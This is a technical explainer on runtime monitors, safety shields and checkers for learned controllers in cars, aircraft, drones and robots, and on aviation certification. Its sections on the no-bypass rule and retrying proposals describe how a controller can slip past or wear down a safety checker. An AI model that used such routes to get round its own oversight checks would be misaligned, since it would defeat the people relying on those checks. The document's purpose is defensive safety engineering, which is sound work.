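When sensor errors have a known limit, a safety margin is enough to account for them. If the car's measured distance is right to within 0.5 m and its speed to within 0.2 m/s, a checker at 20 m/s must allow an extra 1.3 m. But a camera may mistake a vehicle beside a runway for one on it, and a parked van may hide a pedestrian completely. In such cases the sensors provide only evidence about the true state.

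### Predicting a violation from observations

Predictive runtime verification, or predictive monitoring, uses the observations so far to bound the probability that the system will violate a temporal property, which is a requirement on how the state changes over time, such as "no collision within the next ten seconds". If the probability exceeds a threshold, the fallback controller takes over. A shield computes a similar risk, but from a known state.

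*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft landing on a runway that maintenance vehicles may cross. The aircraft's camera system locates the vehicles imperfectly, and the monitor has to decide when the pilot or autopilot should abort the landing.

In a version with two states, a vehicle is either on the runway or beside it. Each second, a vehicle on the runway has a 50 per cent probability of leaving, and a vehicle beside it has a 10 per cent probability of driving onto it. The camera system reports 90 per cent of vehicles on the runway, and 20 per cent of those beside it, as being on the runway. The monitor keeps a belief, which is the probability of each state given all the observations. It starts with a 20 per cent probability that the vehicle is on the runway.

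1. The monitor predicts one second ahead. The probability becomes 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.
2. The camera system now places the vehicle on the runway. The monitor multiplies each state's probability by the probability of this reading, which gives 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162 for "on" and 0.82 × 0.2 = 0.164 for "beside".
3. It rescales the two numbers so that they add up to 1. The probability of "on" is 0.162/0.326, or about 50 per cent.
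4. It averages the risk over the belief. If continuing the landing leads to a collision in 30 per cent of cases with the vehicle now on the runway and in 1 per cent otherwise, the risk is about 15 per cent.

If the next reading places the vehicle beside the runway, the probability that it is on the runway falls to 5 per cent and the risk falls to 2.5 per cent. Engineers can compute the risk for each case before deployment (30 per cent if the vehicle is on the runway, 1 per cent if it is not), so each update takes only a few multiplications.

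The method can't find a hazard that the model leaves out, because that hazard's probability starts at zero and stays there after every update. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that learned world models have the same limit, since better calibration cannot recover a hazard the model doesn't represent.

### Why unresolved choices make this expensive

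The 10 per cent in the example depends on engineers knowing how often drivers enter the runway. If they don't know, they can model the driver's decision as a choice with no assigned probability. A driver who waits never enters, while one who decides to cross has a 50 per cent chance of entering within the second. After the first reading, the probability of "on" is 33 per cent if the driver waited and 82 per cent if the driver decided to cross. The corresponding risks are 11 and 25 per cent, and a cautious monitor must use the higher one.

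The next reading turns these two beliefs into four, and the one after that into eight. With two states, the monitor can discard all but the lowest and highest probability of "on", because the beliefs in between can never lead to a higher risk. With more states, the beliefs fill a shape with many corners, and the monitor has to keep the belief at every corner. Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states where this shape has 2ⁿ corners, so a monitor for 41 states can need over a million beliefs. The monitor needs only one belief if the model has probabilities but no choices, and only one set of possible states if it has choices but no probabilities.

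Discarding more beliefs is unsafe because, as Junges and colleagues show, a belief with a low risk now may have the highest risk after further readings. Rounding small probabilities to zero can also fail, because the next reading may be possible only from a state the monitor has just ruled out.

The first algorithm updates the beliefs after each reading and removes those that are not corners. The second, called unrolling, works without storing beliefs. It builds a model with one copy of the states for each reading so far, and sends every path that disagrees with a reading back to the start. This has the same effect as discarding simulation runs that don't match the observations. Each state in the last copy leads to a "violation" state with a probability equal to that state's risk. The risk the monitor needs is the highest achievable probability of reaching "violation". Computing it takes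 polynomial time, but the model grows with every reading.

Junges and colleagues simulated 50 runs for each model and gave each algorithm one second per reading on a laptop. The table gives the number of runs in which each algorithm kept up for 500 readings.

| Model | States | Corner beliefs | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport, sensor with changing accuracy | 20,232 | 0 | 50 |
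| Same, larger | 41,820 | 0 | 11 |
| Two robots, one with a hidden intention | 377,101 | 50 | 45 |
| Two robots, one with a limited view | 2,161 | 1 | 49 |

Difficulty depends less on the total number of states than on how many remain possible after a series of readings. A different solver completed all 50 runs of the larger airport model but only 35 with the limited view. When the algorithms in the table kept up, they took 10 to 80 ms on average for the 500th reading, and 0.9 s in the slowest case. These times may be short enough for a landing aircraft, but not for a robot arm with a control period of 1 ms.

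### Doing the inference before deployment

A monitor can work without updating a belief about the current state during operation. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, Van der Maas and Junges (2025) construct a small state machine that reads one observation at a time and raises an alarm when it enters certain of its own states. The monitored system is modeled as a hidden Markov model, which has probabilities but no nondeterministic choices, and the monitor receives only observations that depend on the hidden state.

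In one example, a car is on a dry road, on ice, or off the road, and its sensor can't distinguish between the last two. After one dry reading and two icy ones, the probability that the car has left the road is 13/22, or 59 per cent. For sequences of up to three readings and a threshold of 25 per cent, the correct monitor raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row. The riskiest sequence without an alarm has a risk of 10 per cent.

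A program proposes a state machine as the monitor, searches for a sequence of readings that the machine misclassifies, and corrects the machine until no such sequence remains. The search is hard in general (coNP-complete), but it happens before deployment. At run time, the monitor does one table lookup per reading. Van der Maas and Junges obtained monitors that are correct on 10²² sequences, for models with thousands of states. The guarantee holds only for sequences up to a fixed length and only if the model's probabilities are right.

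### Neural monitors

For continuous systems, even predicting the future from a known state can take too long. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) describes how a neural network can learn to imitate the slow computation. Engineers simulate many states before deployment, record which ones lead to a violation, and train the network on the results.

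Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, predicted safety violations from noisy, incomplete observations. One network reconstructed the system's recent states from the observations, and a second predicted whether the system would become unsafe. Training on 50,000 sequences took about 40 minutes. In one test, the networks had only noisy altitude readings from a simulated helicopter with 28 state variables, and were right in 99.84 per cent of 10,000 cases. A separate rule for spotting unreliable predictions rejected 4 per cent of all predictions, including all 16 errors. For an inverted pendulum, the networks were right in 98.4 per cent of cases, and the rule rejected 10 per cent of predictions, including 91 per cent of the errors.

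A prediction took less than 1 µs, but measuring its reliability took 0.3 to 2 ms. High average accuracy doesn't limit the error in any particular state, which is also true of a network trained to copy a Hamilton-Jacobi table.

### From prediction errors to a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out data into a statistical guarantee. Suppose a car predicts the paths of pedestrians. Engineers record 99 walks that they didn't use for training, and note the largest prediction error in each. The 90th smallest of these errors is 1.2 m. For a new walk, the error will be at most 1.2 m with a probability of at least 90 per cent, so the car can keep an extra 1.2 m from the predicted path.

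This works because the new walk's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In general, with N recordings and a permitted error rate α, engineers use the kth smallest error, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The predictor can be arbitrarily bad, but a bad one produces a large margin. k must not exceed N, so a permitted error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 recordings. The 90 per cent is also an average over possible sets of recordings. A formula in *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) implies that about one in twenty sets of 99 recordings would give a true coverage below about 85 per cent.

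The only assumption about the data is exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the recordings and the new case is equally likely. Independent walks from the same population satisfy this. Overlapping pieces of one recording violate it, but Cairoli and colleagues found that their coverage still stayed close to the intended level.

The choice of recordings determines which mistake the guarantee limits. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) calibrated a monitor on 50 simulated flights that became unsafe, which limits missed alarms. The alarm had to come at least 0.25 s before the aircraft's sideways acceleration reached half the acceleration of gravity. They repeated this with ten sets of flights and tested each monitor on 500 more. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit, and the monitor raised few alarms on safe flights.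 But 0.25 s leaves a pilot very little time to react, and 50 flights are too few to guarantee a miss rate below about 2 per cent.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses successful runs to calibrate a failure detector for robots, which limits false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) also limits false alarms over a whole run, for as long as the barrier function is valid. Limiting false alarms alone doesn't make a system safe, because a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets the limit.

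Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, compared monitors that learn a hidden Markov model with monitors that learn to predict the risk directly. Their own method uses the worst probabilities within learned intervals, as some shields do. The times are for one estimate in a test with two robots:

| Monitor | Time per estimate | Main result |
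|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.003 ms | Inaccurate |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 1.6 ms, on a GPU | Very inaccurate |
| Learned model | 1.8 ms | Often underestimated the risk |
| Learned model with intervals | 20 ms | Rarely underestimated the risk |

In a smaller version of the test, the ordinary learned model underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, usually only slightly. With intervals, underestimates almost never occurred, and false alarms rose only modestly. Skurka and colleagues attribute the conformal method's poor results to its being designed for systems without randomness. No method came close to the true risk on a model with 10,760 states.

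### When the checker changes what it predicts

When a checker acts on its predictions, it can change what it is predicting. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, point out that recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car don't represent how people behave in front of an accelerating one. A new safety margin changes how the car drives and therefore how pedestrians walk, which in turn changes the margin the car needs. The old recordings are then no longer exchangeable with the pedestrians' new behavior.

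Their remedy is to start with a margin that is certainly large enough, such as 2 m, and change the car's driving in steps. Before each step, they add to the margin the greatest distance that the change could move a pedestrian. Suppose new recordings support a margin of 1.2 m, and each change of 1 m/s² in the car's acceleration moves pedestrians by at most 0.5 m. A new plan that differs from the old one by up to 0.4 m/s² then needs a margin of 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4 m. The guarantee holds at every step, but it requires a proved limit on how strongly people react to the car, which would be hard to obtain for real pedestrians.

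Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly until the margin settles. This works if each change in the margin causes a smaller change at the next recalibration. For example, if each extra metre of margin makes the other agents' behaviour less predictable by half a metre, the additions are 1, 0.5, 0.25 m and so on, which add up to 2 m. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, success rates were up to 9.6 per cent better than with other conformal methods. The guarantee applies to the behaviour after the margin has settled.

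Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that calibration with one untrusted controller does not by itself give a guarantee for others. Engineers might therefore have to recalibrate each time they retrain the controller. A proof that does not depend on the controller avoids this.

### How much can any checker infer?

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies however the checker works. Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 20 m/s. In state x, nobody is behind the van. In state x′, a child is about to step out. Holding speed is safe in x but not in x′. The limit relates three quantities:

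- δ is the total-variation distance between the observations in the two states. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to the same set of observations. If δ is 0, the observations don't help to tell the states apart, and if it is 1, they always do.
- β is the lost usefulness, the probability that the checker refuses to let the car hold its speed in x.
- ᾱ is the risk, the probability that the checker permits an unsafe action in x′.

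Every checker then satisfies

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

Suppose the checker permits holding speed in x with probability 0.9, so β is 0.1, and suppose δ is 0.2. The checker's decision depends only on the observations and possibly its own random numbers, so its probability of permitting the action can differ by at most 0.2 between the two states. It therefore permits the action in x′ with probability at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the van hides the child completely, δ is 0 and the risk of permitting the action in x′ is at least 0.9.

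These risks apply only when a child is there. If a child steps out from behind one van in 10,000, a 70 per cent risk in x′ adds only 7 in 100,000 to the average risk per van. A monitor based on beliefs might accept that, provided engineers know how often children step out, but a checker that has to keep the risk low in every possible state can't accept it.

Safe driving is still possible under the theorem. Engineers may be able to rule out x′ before deployment, for instance if the road has a fence beside it. The checker can also permit only actions that are safe in both states, such as slowing down enough to stop before the van. If no proposed action is safe in both, the fallback takes over.

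A faster processor does not change δ for a given set of observations, but better sensing can. For sensors with normally distributed noise, Wan and colleagues derive the bound

δ ≤ D√T/2,

where T is the number of readings and D is the difference between the two states' expected readings, in standard deviations of the noise. With D = 0.2, four readings give a δ of at most 0.2. To combine 90 per cent usefulness with a risk of 1 per cent, δ must be at least 0.89, which requires at least 80 readings according to the bound. An exact calculation for one sensor with independent readings gives 256. At 100 readings a second, collecting them takes 2.56 s. A sensor with half the noise would need only 64 readings, or 0.64 s. Faster computation could at most free some time for extra readings, and these don't help if D is zero.

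The car can also move to get a better view. Ma and colleagues suggest creeping forward at a junction where the view is blocked. At 2 m/s, the car from the earlier examples needs only 0.4 m to stop, so in either state it can safely approach the edge of the van until its sensors can see behind the van.

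## Can checking actions replace verifying the learned controller?

If a checker keeps a system safe whatever the controller proposes, engineers don't have to prove anything about the controller. They can retrain it every week or replace it with a different program, and the safety proof still applies. This argument has four premises:

1. Every action goes through the checker before it takes effect.
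2. The checker approves an action only if the fallback controller can still keep the system safe afterwards.
3. The fallback controller works from every state in which it may take over.
4. The real system behaves as the world model describes.

If all four premises hold, safety follows by the same induction as for the car. The proof doesn't use any details of how the controller works, so a new controller can't invalidate it. But a new controller can make a premise false or reveal that one was already false.

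### Can the controller get round the checker?

Every action must go through the checker, a requirement that Wan and colleagues call the no-bypass rule. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault lets the controller write directly to the motors, and that the controller then always chooses an unsafe action. The risk of an unsafe action is then at least 1 per cent, however good the checker is.

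Engineers can also create a bypass if, to save time, they let the checker skip its test whenever the controller reports high confidence. A controller that always reports high confidence would then never be checked, and retraining could produce one unintentionally. The checker can safely use the controller's suggestions to narrow down a set of actions already proved safe, because removing actions from the set can't make it unsafe.

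The rule is easiest to enforce if all commands reach the motors through one channel. Wan and colleagues' proof covers only this case. If steering and brakes had separate checkers, engineers would have to work out the risks again.

### How retrying defeats a reliable test

Suppose a drone has to land, and all ten landing spots below it are occupied. For each spot that the controller proposes, the checker takes a separate noisy measurement, and it mistakes an occupied spot for a free one in 5 per cent of cases. If the controller proposes only one spot, the risk is 5 per cent. If it tries another spot after each refusal, the probability that the checker approves an occupied one is

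1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

With fifty spots, the risk is 0.92. Wan and colleagues derive these figures from an abstract version of the example, assuming that errors are independent. If all the errors have the same cause, such as fog, retrying adds no risk. If no two errors occur together, the risk after ten tries is 0.5.

This can happen even if the controller isn't malicious, because many planners generate several candidates and use one that passes. Replacing a controller that makes one proposal with one that makes fifty can therefore raise the risk from 5 to 92 per cent with the same checker.

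The checker can avoid this problem by certifying a whole set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal. An error then means that the set contains at least one unsafe action. If the probability of such an error is 5 per cent, the risk of permitting an unsafe action is at most 5 per cent however often the controller tries, because the checker tests every proposal against the same set.

For the drone, this requires better measurements. With ten occupied spots and independent errors, the checker must mistake each one for a free spot in no more than about 0.5 per cent of cases. With fifty, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. If the sensors stay the same, the checker will have to refuse more free spots.

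### The separation theorem

Wan and colleagues prove that certifying the whole permitted set is also necessary for the guarantee to hold for every controller. They consider a controller that has access to the true state and every measurement error, and that proposes an unsafe action whenever the set contains one. Its probability of carrying out an unsafe action therefore equals the probability that the set contains one. No controller can have a higher probability, because the fallback replaces any proposal outside the set.

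Here an unsafe action is one after which the fallback isn't guaranteed to keep the system safe. Limiting such actions requires certifying the set, but because some of them may be harmless, a system could avoid accidents without that certification.

Shields and barrier filters define a set of permitted actions, so retrying does not weaken them if the model is correct and the state is known exactly. The same is true of the car's braking test. If the car tests ten accelerations against one measured distance, all ten tests share any error in that distance, so they don't create ten separate chances of error.

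### How much risk can each check take?

Over T checks, the separation theorem gives

risk of an accident ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

Here α_t is the risk that the permitted set at check t contains an unsafe action, and η is the residual risk of the design-time certificate, which could include the risk of a gust too strong for the fallback. The errors don't have to be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. The bound stays the same even if someone replaces the controller during the run.

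Suppose a checker runs 20 times a second for an hour, which is 72,000 checks, and the total risk must stay below 1 in 10,000. If η is negligible, each check may have a risk of about 1.4 in a billion. If η uses up half the total, each check may have a risk of only about 0.7 in a billion. Showing that a risk is this small would take billions of tests without an error, as with rare timing overruns.

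Wan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping chance out of the check itself. The checker maintains a region that should contain the true state, and permits only actions that are safe in every state in that region. This is a calculation, with no random error of its own. If Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the region during the hour, the total risk is at most Γ + η. If the check does involve chance, for example because it simulates random samples, the bound becomes

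Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η,

where ε_t is the risk that the calculation at check t goes wrong.

The region must cover all the state variables together. With 13 variables and independent errors, separate 95 per cent intervals would all be correct only 51 per cent of the time. The region must also stay valid whatever the controller does, which a fixed limit on sensor noise can ensure. It may have to be large, because no checker can reliably distinguish states that produce the same sensor readings.

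### Are the checker and fallback really simpler?

Checking actions gains engineers little if the trusted parts are as hard to verify as the controller. Cofer (2020) raises this potential problem in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. The presentation describes an aircraft that taxis by following the centre line, which a neural network locates in camera images. The checker estimates the aircraft's position using GPS, inertial sensors and a conventional image-processing program, and it can order the aircraft to slow down or stop. Engineers tested the checker by deliberately training the network badly, for example on morning images only, and then running it in the afternoon. The checker intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

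The checker could be simpler than the network because GPS and inertial sensors measure position without interpreting images. This isn't possible for every task. To check whether a car should stop for a pedestrian, the checker has to detect the pedestrian, which may require a neural network of its own. Engineers can then replace the learned planner without a new proof, but replacing the checker's network would require one.

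A new controller can also reveal an old error in the world model. Suppose a car's brakes deliver 5 m/s² when cool but only 4 m/s² when hot. The old controller drove gently and never heated them. The new one heats them by braking hard before every bend, so at 20 m/s the car now needs 50 m to stop, but the checker still uses the cool-brake distance of 40 m. The proof was just as wrong for the old controller, but the mistake went unnoticed through years of driving without an accident. Engineers who replace a controller may not need a new proof, but they should test the new controller together with the checker.

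### What can't a checker provide?

A taxi that never leaves its parking space passes every safety check, so passing the checks doesn't show that a controller does its job. The proof limits the harm a poor controller can do, but the fallback may be in control most of the time.

Some goals aren't safety conditions on states. If a robot has to deliver a parcel eventually, one more detour never breaks the rule. A limit on average energy use over a year depends on past use, so the checker can enforce it only if its state includes a record of that use.

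Other rules do concern states, but the checker may be unable to observe those states. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, give the example of a rule that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table. Their checker uses distance measurements and the robot's position, so it can't recognise a glass.

### Does a filter help or harm training?

If a filter corrects every dangerous action during training, the controller may never learn to avoid danger on its own. Suppose the controller drives towards a wall and the filter brakes in time. The controller receives the same reward as if it had braked itself, so the reward does not favour learning to brake. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a controller can come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it, as the network trained with a shield in Snake did.

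This dependence doesn't affect the safety proof as long as the filter stays in place, but it means the controller offers less protection if the filter fails. Subtracting some reward for each correction would reduce the dependence.

Engineers must also choose which action the learning program records. Some algorithms must record the action the controller proposed and treat the filter as part of the environment. Others can record the filter's corrected action and learn from it as if an expert had demonstrated it.

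*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not limit how good the controller can become, which has also worried researchers. The controller can learn the task while the filter keeps it in the safe set, and together they can still reach the best performance possible under the safety constraint. This requires a sufficiently permissive filter, because the controller can't benefit from safe actions that the filter always blocks.

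The proof concerns the best achievable result, which training may take a long time to reach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program learned to choose the curvature of a drifting car's path. Training converged sooner and the average reward was higher with a predictive filter than without one. At first the filter made large corrections, and the car still strayed so far from its path that episodes ended early. Later the program proposed safer curvatures and needed fewer corrections.

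### Verifying a network to find where it needs no checker

Designers can divide the safety work between verification and checking. Corsi and colleagues split a robot's controller into two networks. A large one, which may be a pretrained model for images and language, works out what the robot has been asked to do. It passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network chooses the action based on these numbers and measurements from the safety sensors.

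Before deployment, a verifier looks for regions of sensor readings in which the small network never outputs a forbidden action, such as driving forward when an obstacle is close. This must hold for every list of numbers that the large network could send. An error in the large network therefore can't cause a forbidden action in these regions, and engineers can replace the large network without repeating the proof. If they retrain the small network, they have to verify it again.

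During operation, the shield lets through every action in the certified regions. Elsewhere, it tests each action and replaces it if necessary. The table gives simulation results.

| Task | Inputs certified | Verification time | Actions replaced | Success without → with shield | Violations without → with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 23 s | 0.09% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
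| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 25 min | 0.12% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Indoor, pretrained robot model | 91.2% | 45 min | 1.13% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 min | 0.74% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% |

A shield that rarely replaces actions can still lower the success rate. With the pretrained robot model, the shield replaced about one action in 90, and the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. A replacement action can be safe and still send the robot the wrong way. The share of certified inputs also doesn't reliably predict how often the shield will replace actions. The custom indoor model had a smaller certified share than the outdoor robot but needed fewer replacements, because replacements also depend on which inputs occur and how the network responds to them.

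The certificate is weaker than a proof for every input, because it establishes only with 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume is unsafe. Corsi and colleagues' bound would limit unchecked unsafe actions to about 0.4 per cent of steps if the indoor robot encountered all inputs equally often, but to only 39 per cent if it encountered some inputs 100 times as often as that. The custom indoor network takes 23 input values, and most combinations of them never occur in practice, so the robot probably encounters some inputs much more than 100 times as often. The tests are therefore better evidence of safety than the bound. A shield that checked every action would avoid this weakness.

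Corsi and colleagues also ran a version of the indoor controller on a physical robot. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 61 per cent of the time and never collided. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 28 per cent of runs. With only 18 shielded runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as about 15 per cent. The simulated version of this robot moves at most 6 cm per decision, so a rule about the current distance is usually enough. A fast car would need a rule that includes its braking distance.

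### Repairing a controller until it needs no checker

The repair program of Kresse and colleagues moves all the safety reasoning to design time. It changes a controller's action in selected cells of the state space until the controller passes verification. Because the controllers are logic circuits, the program can add a small circuit that corrects the output in those cells and leaves every other output unchanged. The correction runs largely in parallel with the original circuit, and the machine needs no checker or fallback.

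Given only the rule that cars must not collide, the program repaired and verified five cruise-control circuits in an average of 19 s each. It changed about 13 per cent of the cells. The circuits' average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861, so making them safe didn't reduce their performance here.

Knowing in advance which states make a collision inevitable avoids much of the search. In a smaller version of the task, repair took 163 s when the program did not record these states, 29 s when it recorded them as it found them, and 3 s when it had the exact braking formula.

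Three controllers for docking a spacecraft took between 15 and 65 minutes. One needed no changes, another needed changes in five cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

A car controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs but failed verification. The program changed 39 cells in 42 s, after which the controller passed. Simulated cars almost never entered some of these cells. The original controller may have had faults there that the simulations missed, or the verifier may have overestimated which states the car could reach. Either way, the repaired controller has a safety proof, which 1,000 simulated runs could not provide.

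With this approach, engineers can't freely replace the controller, because they must verify every retrained version and perhaps repair it. They could do this before each release if the repair takes a minute or an hour. However, Kresse and colleagues use examples with few state variables, and they name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge. Also, if a repaired controller runs alone, nothing detects when the machine no longer behaves as the world model describes.

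### What do aviation regulators accept?

The aviation standard F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote it mainly for drones. Manufacturers can use it for a learned controller, or for a car component whose source code they can't obtain. One aim is to let them upgrade the untrusted function after certification with as few changes to the certification as possible.

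The trusted parts, the checker and the fallback, must meet strict requirements. Aviation engineers assign each function an assurance level, from A if its failure could be catastrophic to E if its failure would not affect safety. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that if the untrusted function would need level A, the checker and fallback need level A too. At every operating point, the aircraft must have a checker that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback, which may be a human pilot, that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, engineers must develop it or forbid the untrusted function to operate.

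An industry standard does not oblige regulators to approve an aircraft. When ASTM wrote the practice, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires safety assurance for each new version of a learned system. It recommends starting with low-risk uses and treats systems that continue to learn in flight as a research topic. The roadmap discusses learned systems in general, so it doesn't specify how much assurance a new version needs if a certified checker limits what it can do.

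European practice is also cautious. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that the European regulator, EASA, will not at first accept machine learning in components at levels A and B. Being part of a larger system also does not by itself lower a learned component's level. An international committee planned to publish a joint standard for machine learning in mid-2026, with the first edition covering only levels C and D. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

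The FAA has agreed on how to certify one neural network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Its developer, Collins Aerospace, chose a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The agreement relies on evidence about the network's training data and test performance, so it doesn't test whether checking actions can replace verifying the learned controller.

Researchers are still studying that argument. NASA and the FAA sought a study, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, which applied runtime assurance to the flight and propulsion controls of a proposed electric aircraft that takes off vertically. A later US project assessed runtime assurance among other methods. Its final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still calls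 for new standards and certification processes specific to AI.
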